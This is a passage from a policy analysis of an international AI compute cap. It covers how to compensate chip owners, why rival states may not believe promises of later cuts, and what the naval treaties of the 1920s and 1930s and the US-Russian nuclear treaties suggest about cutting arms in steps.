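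A published schedule could weaken this lobby by changing what companies buy. Given five years' warning, companies could depreciate most of their present equipment and replace it with chips suited to inference or with smaller clusters. A company that did this would lose little from the next cut, and might even resent a delay that rewarded less prepared rivals. But this only works if investors believe the schedule. If they expect governments to give way, they will keep funding large training clusters, which will give them more to lose and make them lobby harder.

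Long notice also has drawbacks. Developers could rush through large training runs before the cut, and a schedule fixed years ahead may turn out far too loose. The parties could publish a minimum reduction for each year, keep the right to cut further, and compensate owners only for cuts beyond the minimum.

### Ways to pay the owners

The simplest form of compensation is for governments to buy the chips. Scher and colleagues include this in their plan, and would also have governments buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody can repair them in secret. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers were using 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the draft's price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, these would cost about $190 billion new. Governments would pay less for used chips, and could recover some of the money by renting them out to run existing models.

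Owners could instead keep their chips and move them to monitored sites in return for subsidised electricity. This costs the state less because owners still earn income from the chips. The subsidy makes up for the inconvenience of moving and being inspected, but it may not cover the lost income from training.

American owners might also seek compensation under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a legal route to centralising chips. Owners would probably get little under it for a training ban alone. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for raisins it demanded from growers. But in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it upheld an uncompensated ban on selling eagle feathers, partly because owners could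 keep the feathers, even though selling them was the most profitable use. A cap on training resembles the feather ban, while seizing or destroying the chips would be closer to taking the raisins. Congress could still choose to compensate owners for political reasons.

The last option is an international fund that pays for losses in member countries. One already exists for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

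### Three precedents

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone agreement, has collected roughly $5 billion since 1991, nearly all from rich countries. It pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of giving up the banned chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China accepted $150 million in 1999 to stop producing CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, and in 2013 the fund approved up to $385 million for China to stop producing HCFCs, their temporary replacements. Developing countries had almost completely stopped producing and using CFCs by 2010.

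The fund shows that China will accept inspections and closures in return for payment, at least where substitutes exist. But the fund has never dealt with an industry as large as AI. Its total income over more than thirty years equals about two and a half days of the four American companies' current capital spending.

The United States has also paid a former enemy to disarm. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Russia earned about $17 billion by the time deliveries ended in 2013, and for much of that period the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Taxpayers bore little of the cost because power companies bought the fuel. Price disputes still interrupted the trade, and in 1998 Congress had to provide $325 million to keep it going.

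Chips have willing buyers, as the uranium did, so a purchasing agency could sell time on them for inference. But unlike the uranium, chips lose most of their value within a few years. Their owner can also use them for training again at once, whereas diluted uranium must be enriched again before it can be used in a warhead. A chip purchase would therefore need lasting inspection to achieve the same security. A deal would also be easier if the seller were short of money, as Russia was in 1993, but neither AI power is today.

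Germany's coal exit is closer to the American problem, since a rich state paid companies on its own territory. A 2020 law granted two lignite (brown coal) producers a total of €4.35 billion, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. For hard-coal plants, the government held auctions in which owners bid the payment they would accept to close, under a ceiling that fell in later rounds. Owners who waited risked having to close without compensation. The first auction retired 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, or about €66,000 a megawatt, against a ceiling of €165,000. The plants included Moorburg in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015.

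The auction made owners reveal how little some of their plants were worth to them, which a government buying chips would also want to know. But an auction needs many competing sellers, and a handful of companies own most large AI clusters. A chip purchase might therefore look more like the lignite deal, which the government negotiated with two firms and critics attacked as too generous. The European Commission examined RWE's share for more than two years before approving it. In 2022, RWE agreed to bring its exit forward from 2038 to 2030 without further payment, but the same deal kept two units open longer because Europe was short of gas. An American president who feared a shortage of compute could make a similar exception.

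### Who would pay a rich state?

The Multilateral Fund works because rich countries pay poorer ones, but the United States has no richer country to pay it. Congress would be very unlikely to compensate ByteDance for idle chips, and Beijing would be just as unlikely to compensate Microsoft. Each power would probably have to pay its own companies. The United States could afford to, since $100 billion is less than 2% of a year's federal spending. Paying the companies could weaken domestic lobbying against a cut, but it would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without reducing the agreement's cost to the country.

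An international fund would make more sense for late entrants. They have few chips to sell, so the fund could instead pay for the monitoring help and supervised compute that MIRI would offer them.

Compensation can encourage companies to build too much if they expect it, whoever pays. In the calculation above, four years' notice reduces the loss because companies stop buying chips they will not be able to use. If they expect the state to cover the loss, they have no reason to stop, and the loss rises back towards the $156 billion calculated for a cut without notice. A United Nations carbon-credit scheme had a similar effect when it paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making refrigerant. The credits became worth more than the refrigerant, and some factories made extra refrigerant so that they could destroy more HFC-23.

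The Multilateral Fund dealt with this problem by refusing to pay for CFC-based capacity that companies installed after 25 July 1995. A compute agreement could set a similar date, preferably before negotiations became public, and pay no more than the depreciated value of older chips. But spending is growing so fast that most of the world's AI chips might soon be newer than the cut-off. Their owners would have the most to lose and no right to payment, and governments would come under heavy pressure to move the date.

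## Why might rivals disbelieve promises of future reductions?

Even a sincere promise to lower the cap may not convince a rival, because the cut comes years after the promise. Suppose the United States promises at signing to make a large cut in three years, and the promise helps persuade China to join. By the time the cut is due, China has already joined and may already have let inspectors into its data centres. The United States then has less reason to make the cut, because it already has what it wanted in return. Negotiators on each side can foresee this problem with the other's promises when they sign.

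### Plans that stop being worth carrying out

A plan that is best when a government makes it may no longer be best when the government has to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But if people build anyway, the best choice is then to protect their houses with dams. Builders know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

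The plans in these examples fail even though the government has good goals and nobody lies or miscalculates. Under a cap with scheduled cuts, training clusters are like the houses on the flood plain, because companies keep building them if they expect governments to relent.

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that leave a government little choice later. They say a rule should be slow to change and simple enough for the public to notice any departure from it. They suggest that Congress could delay new tax and monetary rules for two years before they take effect. A fixed formula for the cap, such as cutting it to a third of its previous level each year, would be simple in this sense, but the parties would have to accept its forecasting errors.

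In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and slow or pause specified work when the signs appear. This would be more flexible than a fixed schedule and would track the danger better. But it would leave the decision to the governments, which would have to agree that a sign had appeared just when they had the most to lose by agreeing.

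Domestic rules are also backed by courts and legislatures, but no such body can force the United States or China to cut its training compute. Political scientists have worked out how the lack of such an authority affects war.

### Bargains that fail without bad faith

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war costs both sides something, there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He argues that rational governments miss it for two main reasons. They may hide their real strength or resolve to get better terms, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to conflict but one will later gain by breaking it. The costly alternative to a compute cap is a race, and it could also be war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence,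 and predicts that commitment problems will add more to the danger of war than hidden information will.

Fearon's clearest case is a state that is growing stronger while its rival declines. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing would stop it from breaking that promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, even if it does not fear invasion, because the settlement it would have to accept later is bad enough. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans in return for peace, but everybody could see that a stronger Russia would push harder. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

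"Lack of trust arises here from the situation", Fearon writes, and it would arise even if each government understood the other's motives perfectly. Summits where American and Chinese leaders explain their intentions could help with other problems, but not with this one.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition under which such bargains fail. The surplus from peace is everything the two sides have to share, minus what each could secure by fighting now. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than that surplus in a single period, after discounting the future.

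Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, or 10 in total if each year counts for 10% less than the one before. By fighting now, the rising state could secure 3 and the declining state 5, so fighting would lose them 2 between them. If the rising state could secure 5 by fighting next year, the most it can credibly offer its rival is all of this year's benefit and half of everything after that, worth 5.5 today. The declining state accepts, since fighting would bring it only 5. But if the rising state could secure 6 next year, its best credible offer falls to 4.6, and the declining state fights. Both would do better under a lasting division that gave the rising state more than 3 and the declining state more than 5, but the rising state cannot commit itself to keeping one.

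In a compute agreement, the bargain itself may shift the balance of power. Fearon's closest example is Finland, which refused to cede tiny islands near Leningrad to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. But in a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, the two states never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly, and the one under pressure keeps conceding. War requires a sudden jump in power, as when an army gains a mountain pass. Powell adds that if fighting destroys a share of what the states are fighting over, the jump must be fairly large to cause war.

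Most cuts to a compute cap would probably shift power gradually. But a cut could shift it suddenly if it left one state just short of the compute it needed to automate AI research, while its rival had found a way to do so with less.

### How large a cut would a state sit through?

A small model with invented numbers shows how the next cut could affect a state's decision to stay. If the state starts a race now, its chance of winning is p. If it waits a year, until after the next cut, its chance is p − D. Victory is worth 1, defeat is worth nothing, and racing costs c. A year under the agreement is worth s, and the state multiplies next year's gains by a discount factor d. It defects now if

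p − c > s + d(p − D − c)

The left side is the value of racing today, and the right side is the value of waiting one more year and then racing on worse terms. With p = 0.6, c = 0.2, s = 0.1 and d = 0.95, racing today is worth 0.40.

| Fall in the chance of winning (D) | Value of waiting a year | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.433 | Waits |
| 0.08 | 0.404 | Waits, barely |
| 0.10 | 0.385 | Defects |
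| 0.20 | 0.290 | Defects |

The state switches from staying to defecting when D reaches about 0.084. It would leave over a single cut that set it back 20 percentage points, but it would accept four cuts of 5 points each if they came a year apart, because it would enjoy a year of peace before each one. If all four cuts came within one year, each three-month wait would bring only a quarter of that benefit, and the state would defect at once (0.40 against 0.37). As in Powell's condition, the outcome depends on how fast power shifts relative to the value of peace in the meantime, so splitting a cut into smaller ones doesn't help if they come too quickly.

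The rival could also pay the state to stay in the agreement. Before a cut that takes away 20 points, the quiet year, including the payment, would have to be worth a little over 0.21, about twice the original figure.

D also depends on how the parties divide the cuts. Proportional quotas may hardly change the leader's chance of winning, while an equal ceiling could reduce it sharply.

The model simplifies by assuming that the state knows its exact odds, that the rival neither cheats nor responds, and that a race cannot end in catastrophe for both. It also assumes that the race starts by next year, so the state is only choosing when to defect. Most of the pessimism comes from that last assumption.

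### The leader's fear and the follower's

The United States would be the declining state, at least under an agreement that let China catch up in compute. Washington would have to consider what Beijing might demand after catching up, such as a larger quota or an end to the remaining export controls, and would have little reason to believe a Chinese promise to demand nothing. Fearon mentions a remedy in which the rising state limits the sources of its own new strength. The rising state can gain from this because its rival then has less reason to act early. China could accept a ceiling on new chip factories while the United States made its cuts, but that comes close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

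China fears that the United States will cancel its own cuts. As the leader, the United States has the most idle hardware and could resume large training runs soonest. China's concessions may be hard to reverse, because it cannot take back what inspectors learn inside its data centres. If China admits inspectors in the first year and the United States makes its deep cuts in the third, China must make its concession before it knows whether the United States will keep its promise. Scheduling concessions of similar value for the same dates would reduce this fear, though the two sides would have to agree on how many chips an inspection is worth.

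Wagman treats the two fears as symmetrical, in that neither government will hold back unless it is confident that something also constrains the other. They differ in that the leader mostly fears what will happen if both sides keep the agreement, while the follower mostly fears that the leader will break it.

Growing stocks of chips could weaken trust even between states that comply. Unlike the shifts that Powell studied, *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a pause in which the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips, so a secret project that starts later catches up sooner. In its illustrative example, a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen model, while one that began cheating after two years of compliance would need less than six. The leader would have more to fear from a broken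 promise each year, even though the follower had kept every promise so far. Shrinking quotas for total compute would slow or reverse this trend, but a cap on the size of training runs would not.

### New governments and doubts about the danger

The winner of the 2028 American presidential election could abandon a cut scheduled for 2030. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons why bargainers cannot commit themselves. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations, and therefore their present decisions. By the same logic, if Beijing thinks a candidate who opposes the cuts is likely to win, it will discount them while the government that promised them is still in office. China has no contested national elections, which may make its promises look steadier, but its leaders would also meet less domestic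 resistance if they changed their minds.

Even a president who stays in office may have reasons to delay promised cuts. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that the ruling party in the United States is also competing to win the next election, which can push it towards choices that harm the country later. A president might well postpone a cut that would idle data centres in an election year.

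A successor may also doubt that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify the cost. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief decides whether a halt to superintelligence serves a state's own interest. They measure the cost of losing control of an AI against the value of winning a race safely, which they set at 1. In one of their cases the winner takes everything, small advantages matter a great deal, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Their formulas then give these thresholds:

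| Whose choice | Joins a mutual pause if the cost is above | Pauses even if the rival races, if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| A follower with a 20% chance | 3.1 | 14.8 |

A government that rates the harm at 2 would keep a mutual pause with an equal but break one with a much stronger rival. The weaker state is harder to keep in a pause because cutting corners on safety could greatly improve its poor chances of winning, while the leader will probably win anyway. The weaker state's doubts about the danger therefore matter more than the leader's to whether the pause lasts.

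Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same known cost, but actual governments would have to guess how their rival sees that cost and how later governments would see it. A government might exaggerate its alarm to make its rival slow down, and some people in China interpret the American debate this way. The agreement could also weaken its own support, because several years without a disaster would make the danger look smaller, whether or not the cap had prevented one.

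The same paper cites expert statements, polls and the Biden executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, as evidence that concern has risen since 2023. Public concern may well be rising over the long run, but a schedule of cuts requires governments to still be concerned in each year that a cut is due. The paper also models a single choice between racing and pausing, so it cannot show whether a state that joined would make the later cuts.

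### Repeated dealings

The two-period model assumes that a race will happen regardless. If the agreement could last, a state would compare the 0.40 it gets from racing with a benefit of 0.1 every year, which is worth 2 in total at the same discount rate. It would then have good reason to make its cuts so that its rival would keep making its own. Small early cuts would also let each state see the other keep its word before much was at stake.

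A state that expects to gain nothing if the agreement collapses still does better by staying in, provided the agreement has at least a 79% chance of surviving each year. A 50% chance of surviving each four-year presidential term is enough, since it equals about 84% a year. A one-in-three chance equals about 76% a year, so the state would defect. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. Neither government has a reason to break an agreement that both expect to survive, but if both expect it to collapse, each wants to defect first.

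Fearon describes a situation in which repeated interaction does not make promises credible. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share the town, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, because the victim of a successful ambush would be dead. The same problem could arise if a state could secretly break the cap, build superintelligence and permanently disarm everyone else.

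The numbers above avoid this problem because they assign peace a high value. If a year under the agreement is worth only 0.04, a lasting agreement is worth 0.8. That is still twice the value of an open race, but less than the 1 a state would gain from a secret dash that was certain to succeed and cost little. At 0.04 a year, repeated dealings can support the cuts only if a secret dash is likely to fail or the rival is likely to discover it in time.

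### If both sides would lose a race

The other reply is that a state gains little by defecting if it believes a race would be disastrous for everybody. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the AI race is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if the other does. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that is 90% confident it could control a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds the risk that the race itself provokes a conflict that turns nuclear. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds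 that including such cumulative risks in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The two-period model changes in the same way. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, which the state considers as bad as victory is good. Racing now is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than the 0.10 from a single quiet year. If the state trusts its rival to hold back, it stays in the agreement, however large the next cut is. If it expects the rival to race anyway, holding back is worth −0.20, because the state faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so it races too. Fear of catastrophe removes the reason to break a working agreement, but each side still has to believe that the other shares the fear.

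Extreme fear of a race can also make cheating harder to deter. A state that catches its rival cheating is supposed to respond by restarting its own programme. In the most dangerous scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a race at the start of a pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than join one. The follower knows this, so the threat of a restart does not deter it from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. An agreement that had to work from its first day would need another response to cheating, such as the attacks on data centres that Plan A allows.

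## What happened when rival powers agreed to reduce arms in steps?

Rivals have good theoretical reasons to doubt each other's promises of later cuts, but great powers have made such promises and kept many of them. Between the world wars, the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped much of their battleship strength and kept to a fixed ratio for over a decade. From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear weapons, and by 2018 they had cut deployed warheads by more than four-fifths, as counted under the treaties. Both sets of limits have since lapsed.

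### Washington: one large cut, then a freeze

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battle fleets that they could hardly afford. On 12 November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. He said that the only adequate way out of the competition was "to end it now". *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) reprints the speeches and the plan, which lists ships by name. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* gives the American totals in the table, which counts unfinished ships at their completed size.

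| | Capital ships to scrap | Tons to scrap | Tons left | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 500,650 | 63% |
| Britain | 23 | 583,375 | 604,450 | 49% |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 299,700 | 60% |

The United States, the country best able to win a building race, offered to give up the most. Fifteen of the ships it offered to give up were new, and it had already spent over $330 million on them. The offer also avoided most of the commitment problem, because nobody had to trust a promise about a distant year. Under the final treaty, signed in February 1922, navies had to disable surplus ships within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, they did so exactly as the treaty directed.

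The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese planners thought they needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the Pacific, so 60% seemed likely to lead to defeat. Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, accepted it in exchange for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The ban covered America's Pacific islands other than Hawaii and those near its own coasts, as well as Hong Kong, Formosa and several Japanese island chains (treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). An American fleet that crossed the ocean without forward bases would arrive weaker, so Japan's 60% would count for more in its own waters.

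Japan also feared an arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), by a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, quotes the Japanese navy's advice to its delegation. Senior officers still considered 70% essential, but they advised giving way because Japan could not match the United States in a race. American code-breakers were reading Japan's cables, which confirmed that Japan would accept 60%. This largely removed the problem of hidden resolve that Fearon describes, but negotiators seldom have such intelligence.

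Costlow argues that the treaty mainly formalized decisions governments had already made. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan on ten years without a major war, Congress wanted to spend less, and Kato saw no chance of completing the fleet Japan had planned. This explains much of the treaty's early success. But a government that wants to save money may still build warships if it expects its rivals to, and the treaty made it safer for all three to stop building.

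### Geneva and London

The Washington treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so naval competition shifted to cruisers. In 1927 President Coolidge called a conference in Geneva to extend the ratio to smaller ships. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, about 560,000 tons, to protect its trade routes. The United States proposed 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, which would have suited the fewer, larger cruisers it wanted for the Pacific. Japan again sought a 70% ratio, but it was the dispute between Britain and the United States that ended the talks after six weeks.

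The two main opponents both accepted equality in principle but disagreed about how many ships it should allow, so resentment of an inferior ratio cannot explain this failure. The U.S. Naval Institute history also blames bad preparation, lost tempers and heads of government who risked none of their own prestige. The battleship limits survived because the Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936 whatever happened at later conferences, and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice.

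The three powers did better in London in 1930, after the stock-market crash had made savings urgent and political leaders had taken charge of the negotiations. They agreed not to start building replacement battleships before the end of 1936, and to scrap or convert nine existing ones. That left the United States and Britain with 15 capital ships each and Japan with 9, several years earlier than the Washington replacement schedule required. This second step in the reductions kept the 5:5:3 ratio.

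The parties also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have almost 70% as much tonnage as the United States in these classes overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, which both navies valued most. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly. Japan would have 72% of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935, and its share would then fall until 1938. The parties planned another conference for 1935, so Japan would renegotiate when its position was strongest and about to get worse.

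### Why Japan gave notice

The Japanese navy split over the Washington terms. The Treaty Faction thought Japan would lose an unlimited arms race, while the Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Kanji Kato, insisted on a fleet 70% the size of America's. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the opposition, which was strongest among Naval General Staff officers. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed Emperor Hirohito's support to get the London treaty through. A gunman shot Hamaguchi later that year, and he died of his wounds in 1931. Kato lost the argument over the treaty but then helped drive its supporters out of influential posts.

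Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and was free of the limits at the end of that year. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

Japan's own explanation was the unequal ratio. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". According to *Japan to Act*, a 1934 Press Association report, he offered to discard half the Japanese navy in return for a common upper limit. For battleships, this would have meant a ceiling of 157,500 tons. Japan's allowance would have fallen by 50% and the United States' by 70%, and the American and British navies would still have had other oceans to guard. Japan might have made that offer because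 it felt hurt by its inferior status or because it planned to dominate the western Pacific.

The ratio also doesn't explain the timing, since Japan had lived with it for twelve years. Domestic politics explains it better. Naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister in 1932, and civilian leaders became much less able to overrule the navy. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, asks why the government took up the navy's demands despite the danger. *Return to great power competition* describes the navy's publicity campaign, which began through friendly journalists and became more direct from the middle of 1933.

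The balance of power was also changing. Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Because the United States had not built up to its own limits, Japan was in a stronger position than the ratio suggested, but in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships. Costlow argues that the slow American and British response tempted Japanese leaders to think they could win a race. By then governments had also lost their financial reason for restraint. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, leaders in the 1920s expected lower spending to bring prosperity, but in the mid-1930s they found that building warships helped their economies recover.

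The ratio gave the Fleet Faction a lasting grievance. The grievance became strong enough to end the treaty only when the navy had gained power at home and the reasons for saving money had faded. Secretary of State Cordell Hull regretted Japan's decision, but conceded in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934) that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

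Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that limited the size of ships and guns. It included an "escalator clause" that let them raise the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if Japan or Italy refused to join. Such a clause protects members against an outsider, but it also lets one state's refusal loosen the limit for everyone.

### From counting missiles to counting warheads

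In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Soviet Union could keep more launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and better missile technology. American senators disliked the unequal totals and insisted that later treaties set equal limits, so the stronger power can resent an unequal ratio too.

SALT did not limit warheads. The United States had already begun to put several on each missile, and the Soviet Union followed. If each of 1,000 frozen launchers carries three warheads instead of one, the force can strike three times as many targets without breaking the agreement. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000 long-range warheads. This growth under a fixed limit on launchers is the closest nuclear parallel to the way a fixed compute cap loosens as algorithms improve.

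SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 2,400 launchers and bombers each and would have lowered that limit to 2,250 by the end of 1981. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the U.S. Senate did not ratify the treaty. Both governments largely observed its limits until 1986, but the Soviet Union never cut its total of about 2,500 launchers and bombers to 2,250.

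The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 limited warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them. Its warhead ceiling fell in steps, to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The United States and Russia met the last deadline in December 2001.

| Treaty | Main limit for each side | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers frozen, at unequal totals | For five years | Both sides added warheads |
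| SALT II (1979) | 2,250 launchers and bombers | End of 1981 | Never ratified, Soviet cut not made |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads | December 2001 | US about 5,950, Russia about 5,520 |
| START II (1993) | 3,000–3,500 warheads | 2003, later 2007 | Never took effect |
| SORT (2002) | 1,700–2,200 warheads | End of 2012 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads | February 2018 | US 1,350, Russia 1,444 |

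START I is the best evidence here that rivals can keep promises to cut arms later, but the conditions were unusual. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing the treaty, Russia could not afford to maintain its old arsenal, and the United States helped pay to dismantle it. By the time the cuts were due, the two governments no longer saw each other as the enemies they had been.

New START also required smaller reductions than its limits suggest. Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty took effect in 2011, already under the limit it had seven years to meet. The United States had about 1,800. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the new limit 74% below START I's, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates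 that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers.

### Why START II failed and New START expired

START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Its totals were the same for both countries, but the ban mainly affected Russia, which kept much more of its force on such missiles. To maintain parity with the United States, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Russian parliament delayed approval until 2000, amid anger over NATO's expansion and its bombing of Serbia, and then attached conditions about missile defence. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited such defences.

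START II faced several pressures, so it is hard to isolate one cause of its failure. Its equal limit burdened the two countries unequally, Russian politicians distrusted American intentions, and defensive weapons outside the treaty threatened to reduce the value of the missiles Russia kept. Yet the two countries continued to cut their arsenals after the treaty failed, and in 2002 they agreed on a lower limit that let each choose its own mix of weapons. This fits Costlow's argument that governments often sign limits they already intend to meet.

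New START broke down even though its limits were equal. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, but the Federation of American Scientists cites an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

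In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a deal. A few days later, Russia said it would continue to respect the limits as long as the United States did (Associated Press report, summarised by Wolf, 2026). Trump turned down the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of agreement that included China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

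The main American argument for replacing the old two-sided limits is that China's nuclear arsenal is growing. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* puts that arsenal at about 600 warheads, increasing by roughly 100 a year. China says it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and will not join disarmament talks for now. A limit that the two largest powers accept can therefore become less acceptable to one of them as a third country's arsenal grows, while that country refuses a limit that would keep it behind. The dispute over Ukraine mattered more to Russia than China's arsenal did.

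Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits on the weapons. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms talks soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* [Russian Deputy Foreign Minister: Nuclear Arms Control Dialogue Will Not Restart in the Near Future] (2026).

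The expiry matters partly because the two countries kept so many warheads in storage. They could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but loading them across the American submarine force would take many months. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each side used all its spare capacity, though it considers this highly unlikely. The Washington treaty gave stronger protection against breakout, because a navy could not quickly replace a ship it had sunk or scrapped. Sealed AI chips would be more like stored warheads, because a state could unseal them and use them again.

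### What carries over to compute

The naval bargain suggests that a state may accept an inferior quota if it gets something that offsets the disadvantage. Japan's 60% quota was more tolerable because the Americans could not fortify their islands nearby. Keeping American chips far from China would help much less, because a data centre in Virginia can train a model as well as one in Guam. Washington would have to offer something else, such as an end to export controls, access to leading models or a share of their profits.

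The gap between the powers is also much larger today. Japan thought 60% of American naval strength was too little, while China has about a tenth of America's AI compute by Davidson's figures. The nuclear treaties had an easier starting point because the two arsenals were similar in size. Equal limits required similar cuts from both sides, and neither had to let a much weaker rival catch up.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to reduce because a country that can be sure of destroying its attacker's cities with a few hundred surviving warheads loses little security when both sides go from 7,950 to 6,000. In the earlier model of how large a cut a state would tolerate, each START reduction had a small effect on the chance of winning. A small lead in AI might matter much more if it let one state automate research and pull further ahead. If so, the parties could make every cut in compute on time,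 as the United States and Russia did with warheads in the 1990s, and still grow more afraid of each other.

Governments also found arms cuts easiest when they wanted to spend less. AI companies are now increasing their spending rapidly, and the US and Chinese governments both see AI as a source of growth. A falling cap would have to stop companies from doing something profitable, whereas the 1922 treaty let finance ministers cancel ships they were struggling to fund. A crash in AI investment could make a cap easier to accept, much as the 1929 crash helped the London negotiators.

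The slow pace of these reductions is harder to reproduce, because a compute cap would have to fall much faster to hold AI capability constant. START I's ceiling fell by about 10% a year between its first and last deadlines, while the compute cap would have to fall by 67% a year if efficiency triples annually. The United States took 28 years to go from about 10,500 warheads in 1990 to the 1,550 limit in 2018, a little less than a sevenfold reduction. A compute cap that shrank threefold each year would fall that far in 21 months.

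Earlier negotiators had time to disagree because warships improved slowly. Battleships served for twenty years, and the Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. When the Geneva talks failed in 1927, the existing limits still restricted battleships, the ships that mattered most, and the three powers could try again three years later. If talks on compute were delayed for three years, an unchanged cap would become 27 times looser.

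## Have climate and ozone agreements tightened as planned?

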